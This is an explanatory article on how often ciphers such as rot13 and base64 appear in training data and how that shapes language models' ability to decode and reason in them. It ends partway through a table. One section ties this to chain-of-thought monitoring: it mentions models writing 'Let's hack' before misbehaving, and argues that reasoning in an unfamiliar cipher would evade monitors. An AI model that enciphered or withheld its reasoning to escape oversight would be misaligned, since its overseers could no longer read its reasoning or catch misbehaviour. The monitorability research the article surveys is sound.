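# How a cipher's frequency in training data affects language models' ability to reason in it

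## What does it mean for a language model to reason in a cipher?

A language model reasons in a cipher when it writes out the steps of a problem in enciphered text instead of ordinary language. Suppose three pens cost two dollars, and someone asks a model for the price of twelve. The model might normally write "Twelve pens are four groups of three, so the price is eight dollars." In rot13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, the same sentence is "Gjryir craf ner sbhe tebhcf bs guerr, fb gur cevpr vf rvtug qbyynef." Models handle some ciphers much better than others, and one possible explanation is how often each cipher appears in their training data. This matters in practice because people read a model's written steps to check what it is doing, and a cipher makes those steps harder to read.

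### Training, prompting and written reasoning

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Some of this text is in cipher. For example, members of puzzle forums post hints in rot13 so that nobody reads them by accident, and web pages embed images as long strings of base64, an encoding explained below. Models are therefore trained on ciphers even when nobody intends to teach them, and they tend to decode the common ones best. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that pretraining shapes everything a model does later. In their view, a model doing mathematics is still a next-word predictor, used for a task it did not develop to do.

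A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often common words or pieces of rarer ones. Most ciphers work letter by letter, which could be difficult for a model that receives "stay" as a single token rather than four letters. To check whether models know how such words are spelled, McCoy and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to spell 1,000 single-token words. Both got at least 99.8% right, so ignorance of spelling doesn't explain their difficulty with ciphers.

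After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on examples of the output they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common practice for building a reasoning model, which is to fine-tune it on long written-out solutions and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike examples placed in the prompt, the text a user sends to the model. In "five-shot" prompting, for instance, five questions with their answers come before the real question, and the model has to infer the pattern from them.

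A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a mechanical reason why these steps help. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed high in the stack can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token back in. Any long enough series of dependent steps has to take this route, so the chain of thought serves as working memory. A chain of thought written in a cipher helps only if the model can put an intermediate result into the cipher and then use it after reading it back.

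### The ciphers, on one short text

Seven schemes cover most of what follows. Morse code and Bacon's cipher have dropped the exclamation mark here.

| Scheme | Rule | "Stay here!" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| rot13 | Move each letter 13 places forward | `Fgnl urer!` |
| Caesar cipher | Move each letter 3 places forward | `Vwdb khuh!` |
| Atbash | Reverse the alphabet, so that a becomes z and b becomes y | `Hgzb sviv!` |
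| Letter reversal | Write the text backwards | `!ereh yatS` |
| Morse code | Give each letter its own run of dots and dashes | `... - .- -.-- / .... . .-. .` |
| Bacon's cipher | Give each letter its own group of five a's and b's | `baaab baaba aaaaa babba aabbb aabaa baaaa aabaa` |
| base64 | Recut the underlying bits into groups of six | `U3RheSBoZXJlIQ==` |

Rot13 and the Caesar cipher are both shift ciphers. A shift cipher is called rot-k, where k is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet, and English has 25 shifts that change the text. Applying rot13 twice restores the original because the two shifts add up to the alphabet's 26 letters, while decoding the Caesar cipher requires shifting each letter back three places.

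Shift ciphers and Atbash don't change digits. A model reasoning in rot13 still writes "4 × 2 = 8" unchanged, so on arithmetic problems the cipher may hide the words but leave the calculations readable, while Base64 hides both.

A computer stores each character of English text as a byte, which is eight bits. Base64 joins three bytes into 24 bits, splits those into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a list of 64 printable characters (Josefsson, 2006, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*). The steps for "Man" are as follows.

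1. The three letters have the byte values 77, 97 and 110, which in binary are 01001101, 01100001 and 01101110.
2. Joined together they make 010011010110000101101110.
3. Cut into sixes, that is 010011, 010110, 000101 and 101110, or 19, 22, 5 and 46 in decimal.
4. The list runs A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, then the ten digits, "+" and "/". So 19 is T, 22 is W, 5 is F and 46 is u.

"Man" becomes "TWFu". If the text ends before a group of three bytes is complete, zeros fill the gap and "=" signs mark it, which is why the table's last row ends with two "=" signs.

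A shift cipher such as rot13 always turns a given letter into the same letter, but in base64 the result also depends on the letter's neighbours and its position in its group of three. For example, "Man" becomes "TWFu", but adding a space in front of it produces "IE1hbg==", which has no characters in common with "TWFu". Base64 is therefore a harder rule than rot13 by most standards, even though both are common.

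The distinction between a cipher and an encoding hardly matters for a language model, because in every row of the table a fixed rule turns readable text into text that most people cannot read at a glance. Some would call base64 and Morse code encodings rather than ciphers, since neither has a key or is meant to keep a secret. Josefsson warns that base64 hides a password from view but gives it no real protection.

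### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"The model knows rot13" can mean at least four things:

- It can decode: given "Fgnl urer!", it writes "Stay here!".
- It can encode: given "Stay here!", it writes "Fgnl urer!".
- It can answer an enciphered question: given "Jung vf gjb cyhf guerr?", it answers "five".
- It can reason in the cipher: given a question in plain English, it writes every step of its chain of thought in rot13 and then answers.

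Decoding and encoding apply the same rule in opposite directions, and in rot13 they are the same operation. Even so, in McCoy and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences from rot13 but encoded only 21% of them. A plausible reason is that decoding produces English, so a model that has worked out half a sentence can guess the rest, while encoding produces letter strings that it can't guess in this way. This can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears on random strings, where there is no English to guess. On *Base64Bench*, a test of how well models handle base64 with no tools and no written reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters and encoded 42%. Most models in that test also decoded better than they encoded, though a few, including Claude Sonnet 4, were better at encoding.

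A model can answer an enciphered question by decoding it first and then solving it in English, so a correct answer is evidence of decoding and ordinary problem-solving, but not necessarily of reasoning in the cipher. The model can also decode the question perfectly and still get the answer wrong for reasons unrelated to the cipher.

Reasoning in a cipher such as rot13 differs from encoding because the model has no plain text to transcribe. It has to work out each step and encipher it at the same time, then build on what it has written, including any mistakes. A model could therefore encode text flawlessly and still fail to reason in the cipher. A correct final answer doesn't show that the model reasoned in the cipher either. The enciphered steps may be gibberish if the problem was easy enough to solve without them, or the model may have switched to English partway through.

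### Scoring

Decoding and encoding can be scored by comparing the model's output with the correct text. The strictest measure, exact match, counts an output as right only if every character is right. It is unambiguous, but it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" enciphered with a shift of twelve, the model decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Exact match gives that output a zero, and would give the same score to a decoding with one wrong letter.

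Edit-distance similarity separates the two. The edit distance between two strings, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A common similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer string. If the right answer is "Stay here!" and the model writes "Stay there!", the distance is 1, the longer string has 11 characters, and the similarity is 1 − 1/11, about 0.91.

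Measured accuracy depends heavily on how closely the output must match the correct text. On *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of items exactly right, and 91.6% when a similarity of 0.95 was enough. The appropriate measure depends on the text, since one wrong character makes a password useless but is barely noticeable in a paragraph. Chains of thought contain both kinds of text, so an error in "groups" is harmless while an error in "eight" can make the answer wrong.

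Ciphered reasoning has no single correct text to compare with, since there are many good ways to solve a problem. Researchers usually score it by accuracy on the final answer, the share of problems that the model gets right. *Broken Chains* (2026) used this method without ciphers. It restricted four leading models to reasoning only in program code, only in comments, or not at all, and compared their accuracy with that under a normal chain of thought. With a cipher, the experimenter also has to decode the chain of thought and check it, because a right answer alone does not show that the model kept to the cipher.

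### Two baselines

We can't interpret an accuracy of 32% in a cipher by itself. The table below gives invented numbers for three imaginary models, each tested on a different set of problems.

| Invented case | Reasoning in plain text | No reasoning | Reasoning in the cipher | What the cipher keeps of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% | 32% | 2 of 50 points |
| Model B | 34% | 5% | 32% | 27 of 29 points |
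| Model C | 80% | 77% | 78% | 1 of 3 points |

The plain-text baseline is the accuracy of the same model on the same problems when it reasons in ordinary language. The no-reasoning baseline is its accuracy when it must answer at once. Models A and B have the same score in the cipher, but Model A gains 50 points from reasoning in English and only 2 from reasoning in the cipher, so its ciphered steps add almost nothing. Model B's problems are hard for it in any language, and reasoning in the cipher helps it nearly as much as reasoning in English would. Model C's problems require so little reasoning that the test can't show whether the model can reason in the cipher, but someone who looked only at the plain-text baseline would call it fluent because it loses just 2 points to the cipher.

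The gap between the two baselines can be large enough for such a test to work. When *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) erased open-weight reasoning models' chains of thought on mathematics problems and then forced an answer, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

The no-reasoning baseline is hard to measure because many models reason even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared asking a model for the answer alone with forcing a direct answer, which they did by writing the opening of the answer for the model and cutting it off after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. In 16 of the 20 published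 comparisons they examined, nothing had stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the no-reasoning condition.

This matters particularly for ciphers. If Model A, asked for a bare answer, worked in English without showing it and scored 70%, its 32% in the cipher would look like a large drop in accuracy instead of a null result. The forced version is safer. It is also increasingly necessary, because Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

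Even a solid gain over a forced baseline may not come from reasoning in the cipher. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had 13 leading models write the numbers from 1 to 100 before answering arithmetic questions. Many of the models became more accurate even though the numbers were irrelevant to the questions, presumably because the extra tokens gave them more room to compute. Model A's 2-point gain could therefore come entirely from the length of the ciphered text rather than its content. Filler does not always help, though. In *Ceiling of a Task*, chains of thought with their tokens shuffled did no better than empty ones. A careful experiment on ciphered reasoning would include a filler condition as long as the ciphered text.

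### Why it matters whether models can do this

Developers and researchers use models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before doing so. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this kind of oversight is an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the same team found that a monitor with access to the chain of thought catches more misbehaviour than one that sees only the model's actions.

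The argument for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring is that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down, and that people can by default read what it writes. Only the first part holds when the model reasons in a cipher. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes coverage, roughly whether the needed reasoning is there, from legibility, whether a reader can follow it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, score each from 0 to 4 and take the geometric mean, the square root of the product. A complete and correct chain of thought that no unaided human could read would score 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, and so 0 overall.

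Monitoring faces other threats besides ciphers, and some are probably nearer. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own report on its Astra model, which found less incriminating information in Astra's chain of thought than in those of earlier models. Anyone who can undo a cipher can still recover the information in a ciphered chain of thought, but no decoder can recover information that the chain of thought leaves out. If models can reason only in ciphers that are common on the web, overseers have a short list to check, and a simple program can reverse every cipher on it. A model that could reason just as well in a newly invented cipher would be much harder to monitor.

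## Which ciphers are common on the web, and do models decode those best?

The idea that models handle a cipher better the more often it appears online comes mainly from a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues. They predicted that language models would decode common ciphers better than rare ones, even when a person would find both equally easy, because neural networks usually do better at a task when they have trained on more examples of it. Shift ciphers are a good test of this because the same procedure solves all 25 of them, and only the number of places each letter moves changes. Most of the scores below come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are better evidence of where the pattern comes from than of what current models can do.

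### How common is each shift?

OpenAI hasn't published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so McCoy and colleagues used C4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. They searched it for phrases that people use when they write about shift ciphers:

- "shift cipher" and "Caesar cipher"
- "rot13" and "rot-13", and the same two spellings for the other 24 shifts
- "the next letter in the alphabet", which often describes a shift of 1
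- "the previous letter in the alphabet", which often describes a shift of 25

They then checked the results by hand, though there were too many to study each one closely. Many had nothing to do with shift ciphers. For example, ROT2 is the name of a gene, and "rot-5" can refer to a scheme for encoding numbers. Of the rest, they kept only documents that mentioned a specific shift and counted each document once, however many of the phrases it contained.

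Rot-13 was by far the most common shift, with about 60 times as many documents as rot-2 and over 100 times as many as rot-12. Rot-1 and rot-3 came next. The reasons are mostly historical. Forum users settled on rot-13 for hiding spoilers, and Julius Caesar used rot-3, which many later writers on ciphers have copied. Rot-1 is the easiest to explain. People use the other 22 shifts much less often.

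### What the count misses

McCoy and colleagues list the assumptions behind their count. C4 has to resemble OpenAI's training data, and the search phrases have to find a fair sample of the documents that mention shift ciphers. The number of documents that mention a shift also has to be a good guide to the number that show it in use, because a document could be counted without containing any enciphered text.

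The assumption about use is probably the weakest. A tutorial on the Caesar cipher names the cipher and prints an example or two, while a puzzle forum can contain hundreds of hints in rot13 without naming it, because the regular members already know. In *Do you know anyone who is literate in ROT13?*, a message-board thread, one person posted a sentence in rot13 that begins "Lbh pna tb gb guvf fvgr" ("You can go to this site"). McCoy and colleagues' method would count this thread once, for the "ROT13" in its title, and would not count the enciphered sentence. It would completely miss the same sentence on a page that never named the cipher.

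McCoy and colleagues tried searching for enciphered text by looking for common words in their shifted forms, but many words turn into other words. In rot13, for example, "be" becomes "or". A dictionary could filter out cases like that, but not cases like "stop", which a shift of 25 turns into "rsno". That isn't in any ordinary word list, but it appears in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. There were far too many of these false hits to check by hand, so they went back to counting mentions.

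The count also covers only shift ciphers. Base64 would be harder to count because pages that contain it seldom include a phrase that identifies it. C4 is also a poor place to look, since its creators removed code by deleting every page with a curly bracket. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because much of the base64 online encodes images, and learning to predict an encoded image gives a model little practice at turning base64 into English. PNG images, at least, would be easy to find, since they all start with "iVBORw0KGgo" in base64.

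For two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo-2, researchers could count ciphers in the actual pretraining data instead of in a stand-in like C4. They could use Infini-gram, a search engine that counts exact sequences of tokens in very large bodies of text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses two of its public indexes, which cover this data. The counts would still be too low, because a sentence with one different comma doesn't match and the OLMo-2 index leaves out the last stage of pretraining.

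Matching by token is awkward for ciphers. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used Infini-gram to count medical terms, notes that a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and therefore the count. "Gur" and "gur", both rot13 for "the", would need separate searches. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by indexing raw bytes instead of tokens. The index covers 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025. It also returns the documents behind each count, so a researcher who searched for "rsno" could see that the results were about an orchestra.

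Infini-gram can also count sequences that occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, which might fully solve the orchestra problem. A passage that contains "gur", "naq" and "gung" ("the", "and" and "that") is almost certainly in rot13. A researcher could run the equivalent search for each of the 25 shifts to count enciphered text instead of mentions. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Xu and colleagues used their index to look for leaked test questions, and later work on ciphers has mostly relied on the 2023 counts.

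### The decoding test

McCoy and colleagues enciphered 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, once with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt included the shift and one example sentence in both plain and enciphered form. The model then had to decode a new sentence.

| Shift | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 0% |
| 13 | 51% | 21% |
| Every other shift | Under 3% | 0% |

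All 25 shifts used the same sentences, so differences in the English can't explain these scores. The size of the shift doesn't explain them either. Larger shifts might be slightly harder because they require more counting, but then rot-2 should score between rot-1 and rot-3, and rot13 should score below all three. In a follow-up paper, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) put the same C4 counts into a regression to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

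GPT-4's three best shifts are the three most common ones in C4. If accuracy were unrelated to frequency, there would be a 1 in 2,300 chance of this, since three shifts can be chosen from 25 in that many ways. But accuracy doesn't rise steadily with frequency. GPT-4 does well on these three shifts and fails on the other 22, with no scores in between, and among the three, the most common has the lowest score. These results are good evidence that frequency matters, but they can't show how much accuracy improves as a cipher becomes more common.

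### Why the wrong answers are good English

When GPT-4 decoded a rot13 sentence incorrectly, it usually came close to the correct text. Its answers were off by an average of 3.4 single-character edits. For rot10 the average was 68.4, so most answers had almost nothing to do with the message. They were still fluent, and many were famous passages. For example, GPT-4 decoded a rot10 sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

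McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A model that decodes a message is looking for the most probable plain text given the enciphered text, and

P(plain text | enciphered text) ∝ P(enciphered text | plain text) × P(plain text).

The first factor on the right represents knowledge of the cipher. For a perfect decoder it would be 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so the second factor, the sentence's probability in ordinary English, would make no difference. Real models estimate the first factor only roughly, so the second one affects the answer. For example, one of the rot13 test sentences ended with the odd phrase "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". If "own" were a thousand times likelier than "owl" at that point in an English sentence, the model would write "owl" only if its knowledge of rot13 favoured "owl" by more than a thousand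 to one.

A model has seen so few examples of a rare cipher that its estimate of the first factor is mostly noise. Its output then depends almost entirely on the second factor, which is high for famous quotations. This would explain the Hamlet example. If this is right, models should also do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even in a cipher they know. McCoy and colleagues tested this in rot13 by replacing some words in their sentences with less likely ones and then shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13%.

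GPT-4 made a different kind of error in rot-2, decoding "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." Some of the new words seem to come from the prompt, which was about ciphers and decoding. But the grammar and about half of the words are right, so GPT-4 had extracted something from the message. Exact-match scoring gives this answer the same score as the Hamlet speech. The gap between common and rare shifts is real, but the scores of 76% and 2% probably overstate it.

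### Why isn't rot13 the best?

GPT-4 scored 25 points lower on rot-13 than on rot-3, even though rot-13 is much more common in C4. McCoy and colleagues call this the one unclear part of their results. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. Rot-13 appears mostly in forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, so training data with fewer forums and more textbooks would contain the shifts in different proportions.

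The kind of document could also matter because texts that explain the Caesar cipher tend to print the plain and enciphered versions side by side, which is what a model needs to learn the mapping. Spoilers posted in rot13 come without the plain version, so one tutorial might teach a model more than many forum posts. This is speculation, but it would explain GPT-4's scores without assuming anything unusual about its training data. Correcting the count would only make the scores more puzzling, since the running text it misses is probably mostly rot13.

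GPT-3.5's results are a problem for both explanations. It decoded 21% of the rot13 sentences and none of the rot-1 or rot-3 sentences, as one would expect from the C4 counts. If models learn ciphers so well from tutorials, GPT-3.5 should have done so too. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different mixes of text, or perhaps only the larger model could learn a cipher from a few worked examples, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

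### Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan

Pig Latin allows a finer comparison than shift ciphers do. Speakers move the consonants at the start of each word to the end and add "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". Words that start with a vowel have no consonants to move, and people add different endings to them. McCoy and colleagues searched for the phrase "pig latin" in C4 and in the Pile, another public collection of text, and sorted the results by the ending each writer used for these words.

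| Ending after a vowel-initial word | "and" becomes | Cases in the Pile | Cases in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -way | andway | 68 | 32 |
| -ay | anday | 46 | 22 |
| -yay | andyay | 26 | 12 |
| -hay | andhay | 8 | 9 |
| -say | andsay | 0 | 0 |

These counts are small, but the order is the same in both collections. It was different in a 2003 survey of how people speak Pig Latin, where many more reported using "-ay" than "-way". The web counts presumably matter more for a model that learned from the web.

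GPT-4 translated English into Pig Latin more accurately when the variant was more common, from 23% for "-hay" to 42% for "-way", even though the variants treat most words identically and their endings differ by a single letter. GPT-4 also tended to use a common variant when asked for a rare one. When told to use "-say" on a sentence that began "in times of crisis", it wrote "inay" instead of "insay", although it got "ofsay" and "artsay" right later in the sentence.

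McCoy and colleagues also invented Boar Etruscan, a language that no model could have seen. It follows the rules of Pig Latin but adds "uv" instead of "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmuv". GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences correctly into ordinary Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. The rules are equally complex, so the drop must come from the unfamiliar ending. This drop isn't directly comparable with the differences between the Pig Latin variants, because Boar Etruscan puts its strange ending on every word, while "-say" affects only words that start with a vowel. Boar Etruscan therefore gives the model many more chances per sentence to make a mistake.

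The choice of variant made no significant difference to either GPT model when translating from Pig Latin back to English. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. If that holds for ciphers generally, a decoding test could underestimate how much a cipher's rarity hurts a model's ability to reason in it, because reasoning in a cipher requires writing in it.

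GPT-4 seems to find sorting in reverse hard only when people rarely write about it, which makes it less likely that scores are lower on rare versions of tasks because those versions are more awkward. "In alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. With numbers, "descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%.

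### Ciphers that nobody has counted

For ciphers other than shift ciphers and Pig Latin, researchers often attribute results to a cipher's frequency without measuring it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that some models could decode Morse code but not Bacon's cipher, and attributes the difference to how much of each the models saw in pretraining. The models decoded Morse well even though it turned each message into 6.9 times as many tokens, which might be expected to make decoding harder. The paper also says that the Caesar cipher is more common in pretraining data than Atbash, which reverses the alphabet.

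Morse code is surely more common online than the cipher Francis Bacon devised four centuries ago. But without a count, it is easy to argue in a circle by inferring that a cipher is common from models' ability to decode it, then using that to explain the ability. Morse and Bacon's cipher also differ in other ways, such as how they break into tokens, so frequency alone may not explain a gap in how well models decode them. Two shift ciphers are easier to compare because they differ only in how many places each letter moves.

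### More models, and newer ones

The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini scored close to zero on every shift. Llama 3 did nearly as badly, although its low accuracy peaked at rot13. This version used rot12 as the rare cipher to compare with rot13, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot13 significantly better.

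Claude 3, one of the new models, decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general rule. It still did better on rot13 than on the shifts around it, so a model can apparently learn the rule and still benefit from practice with a particular cipher. The Pig Latin results also mostly held up, since the frequency of the variant made a significant difference to encoding in every model except Llama 3.

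McCoy and colleagues also clarify in this version that they claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that models can't do them. Better prompts or larger models could therefore raise every score without contradicting this claim. But the test can detect an effect of frequency only while models still make mistakes, so it can't detect one in a model that decodes all 25 shifts perfectly.

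In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on encoding and decoding with several shifts, asking for only the answer. On ordinary English words, it got 64% right with a shift of 3, 11% with a shift of 6 and 4% with a shift of 9. They attribute the gap to how common the Caesar cipher, which traditionally uses a shift of 3, is online. However, 3 was also the smallest shift they tested, so the gap may instead exist because smaller shifts are easier. They didn't test rot13, which is common online but uses a large shift, and so could have separated the two explanations.

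When they let GPT-4o answer however it liked, it wrote out the letter mappings before decoding. It scored 100%, 80% and 68% on English words at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, but 28%, 40% and 32% on nonsense words, where the common shift of 3 had no advantage. Each score rests on only 25 items, so the differences among the nonsense scores could easily be noise. But the lack of any advantage fits Musawi and Lu's suggestion that GPT-4o had memorised what some common English words look like in the Caesar cipher. Models may do better on common ciphers partly because they have memorised enciphered words, which doesn't help with words they have never seen enciphered.

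More recent evidence is mostly informal. According to *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a personal blog post, most frontier models could fluently read and write shifts such as 1, 2 and 3 by March 2025. If so, models became fluent in rot-2 within two years of GPT-4 scoring 2% on it. In April 2026, Sweigart sent one short rot13 message to several chat models (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models all read it correctly, while a safety filter stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from answering. A single message in the most common shift cipher is about the easiest possible test, and it can't show whether the same models would do worse with a shift of 12.

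## Is frequency the cause, or are rare ciphers simply harder?

GPT-4's three best shifts were the three most common ones in C4, but that alone doesn't prove that frequency made them easy. Writers on ciphers may use a shift of 1 so often because it is simple, and a model could do well on it for the same reason. Besides frequency, at least three things could make one cipher harder to decode than another:

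- The number of steps. Moving a letter 12 places may take a model more work than moving it one place, with more chances to go wrong.
- The probability of the output. Models lean towards likely English, so "shrines" should be easier to decode than "xcbrouw" in any cipher.
- Token inflation. Enciphered text usually breaks into more tokens than plain text, and some ciphers inflate a text far more than others.

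Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the first two from frequency. They used shift ciphers because a shift of 13 is both the most common and seemingly the hardest, since it puts every letter as far from its original as the alphabet allows, whichever direction the decoder moves.

### Decoding one word at a time

They built each seven-letter test word by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter token, so that every correct answer was exactly two tokens long for GPT-4. They then used GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to measure how likely each word was to complete the sentence "The word is ...", and sorted the words into five bins by likelihood. The most likely bin contained words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least likely contained strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". They tested 100 words from each bin under all 25 shifts, for 12,500 items in total.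 Because every shift used the same words, the choice of words can't explain why accuracy differed between shifts.

They tried four prompts, each with one worked example.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the decoded word | 0% at most shifts |
| Text | The decoded version of each letter in turn, then the word | 32% on average |
| Math | Each letter's position in the alphabet, the subtraction and the resulting letter, then the word | Better than the text prompt |
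| Number | The same subtractions on a list of numbers, with no letters at all | Nearly perfect |

The number prompt poses the same problem with numbers in place of letters. If a is 0 and z is 25, the rot13 text "fgnl" becomes the list 5, 6, 13, 11. Subtracting 13 from each number, and adding 26 whenever the result is negative, gives 18, 19, 0, 24, which spells "stay". GPT-4 got nearly all of these lists right at every shift. It could therefore do the arithmetic for rare shifts as well as for common ones, so its trouble with rare shifts must have another cause.

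The number prompt removes the alphabet, the awkward tokens and the bias toward English words together, so it can't show which of them causes the difficulty. The math prompt is a closer comparison because it keeps the letters. It gave GPT-4 the position of every letter and made it write out the same subtractions, yet accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13, the common cipher.

Musawi and Lu similarly found that a model can state the rule for a rare shift correctly and still fail to apply it. They asked GPT-4o to write out a table of which letter becomes which, and then to encode or decode a text. Its tables were correct at every shift, but on English words its answers were right 80% of the time at a shift of 3, 10% at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9. GPT-4o also wrote working programs for the task and then gave wrong answers below them.

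### Separating the factors with a regression

To estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's results. It predicts p, the probability that GPT-4 decodes a given item correctly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · input_logprob + β₂ · output_logprob + β₃ · shift_freq + β₄ · shift_level + β₅ · min(shift_level, 26 − shift_level)

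Each β measures how strongly its factor raises or lowers the odds of a correct answer.

| Term | What it measures | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| input_logprob | How likely the enciphered string is as text, according to GPT-2 | Whether strange-looking input is harder to decode |
| output_logprob | How likely the correct answer is as text | Output probability |
| shift_freq | How often the shift appears in the C4 counts | Frequency |
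| shift_level | How many places back each letter must move | Number of steps, if the model always moves backwards |
| min(shift_level, 26 − shift_level) | The shorter of the two routes | Number of steps, if the model can move either way |

The last term accounts for the alphabet wrapping around. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so a shift of 25 should be as easy as a shift of 1 for a model that can move in either direction.

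Every term in the regression except the input's log probability had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Output probability, frequency and the number of steps each seem to matter even after controlling for the other two.

The p-value for frequency probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 12,500 items cover only 25 shifts, each with one frequency, and rot13 is far more frequent than the rest. The shift_freq term therefore mostly measures whether GPT-4 does better on rot13 than the cipher's difficulty would suggest. As Prabhakar and colleagues point out, a shift such as rot-1 is simple as well as frequent. The other common shifts therefore can't add much, and this experiment's evidence for frequency comes largely from rot13.

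### The dip in the middle and the spike at 13

With the text prompt, GPT-4's accuracy falls as the shift grows from 1 to 12 and recovers as the shift approaches 25, with a spike at 13. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, show similar trends.

A model that counts along the alphabet by the shorter route and sometimes miscounts would be expected to show this dip and recovery. If it has a 1% chance of error for each place it moves a letter, it gets a seven-letter word right with probability 0.99^(7m), where m is the shorter distance. That is 93% at shifts of 1 and 25, 43% at a shift of 12 and 40% at a shift of 13. These percentages are only an illustration, but for any error rate, accuracy should be lowest at a shift of 13. Instead, GPT-4 was most accurate at that shift with both the text and the math prompt, which is hard to explain by difficulty.

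GPT-4's mistakes are also evidence that it used both routes. In rot-20, for example, "s" becomes "m", and a decoder can recover "s" by moving 20 places back or 6 places forward. GPT-4 sometimes seemed to mix these up, moving 6 places back and getting "g". Prabhakar and colleagues found this kind of error at all four shifts they checked for it, from 20 to 23.

These mix-ups suggest another reason for the spike. At a shift of 13, going the wrong way still gives the right letter, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same place in the alphabet. If GPT-4 went the wrong way on one letter in twenty, it would get about 30% of seven-letter words wrong at a shift of 12 and none at a shift of 13. The regression has no term for this symmetry, so some of the effect attributed to frequency may be due to the symmetry instead.

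### Right answers after wrong steps

The letters GPT-4 writes before its final answer help distinguish the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. Prabhakar and colleagues checked whether these letters spelled the correct word and whether the final answer was correct, for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words at two shifts.

| Words | Shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
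|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

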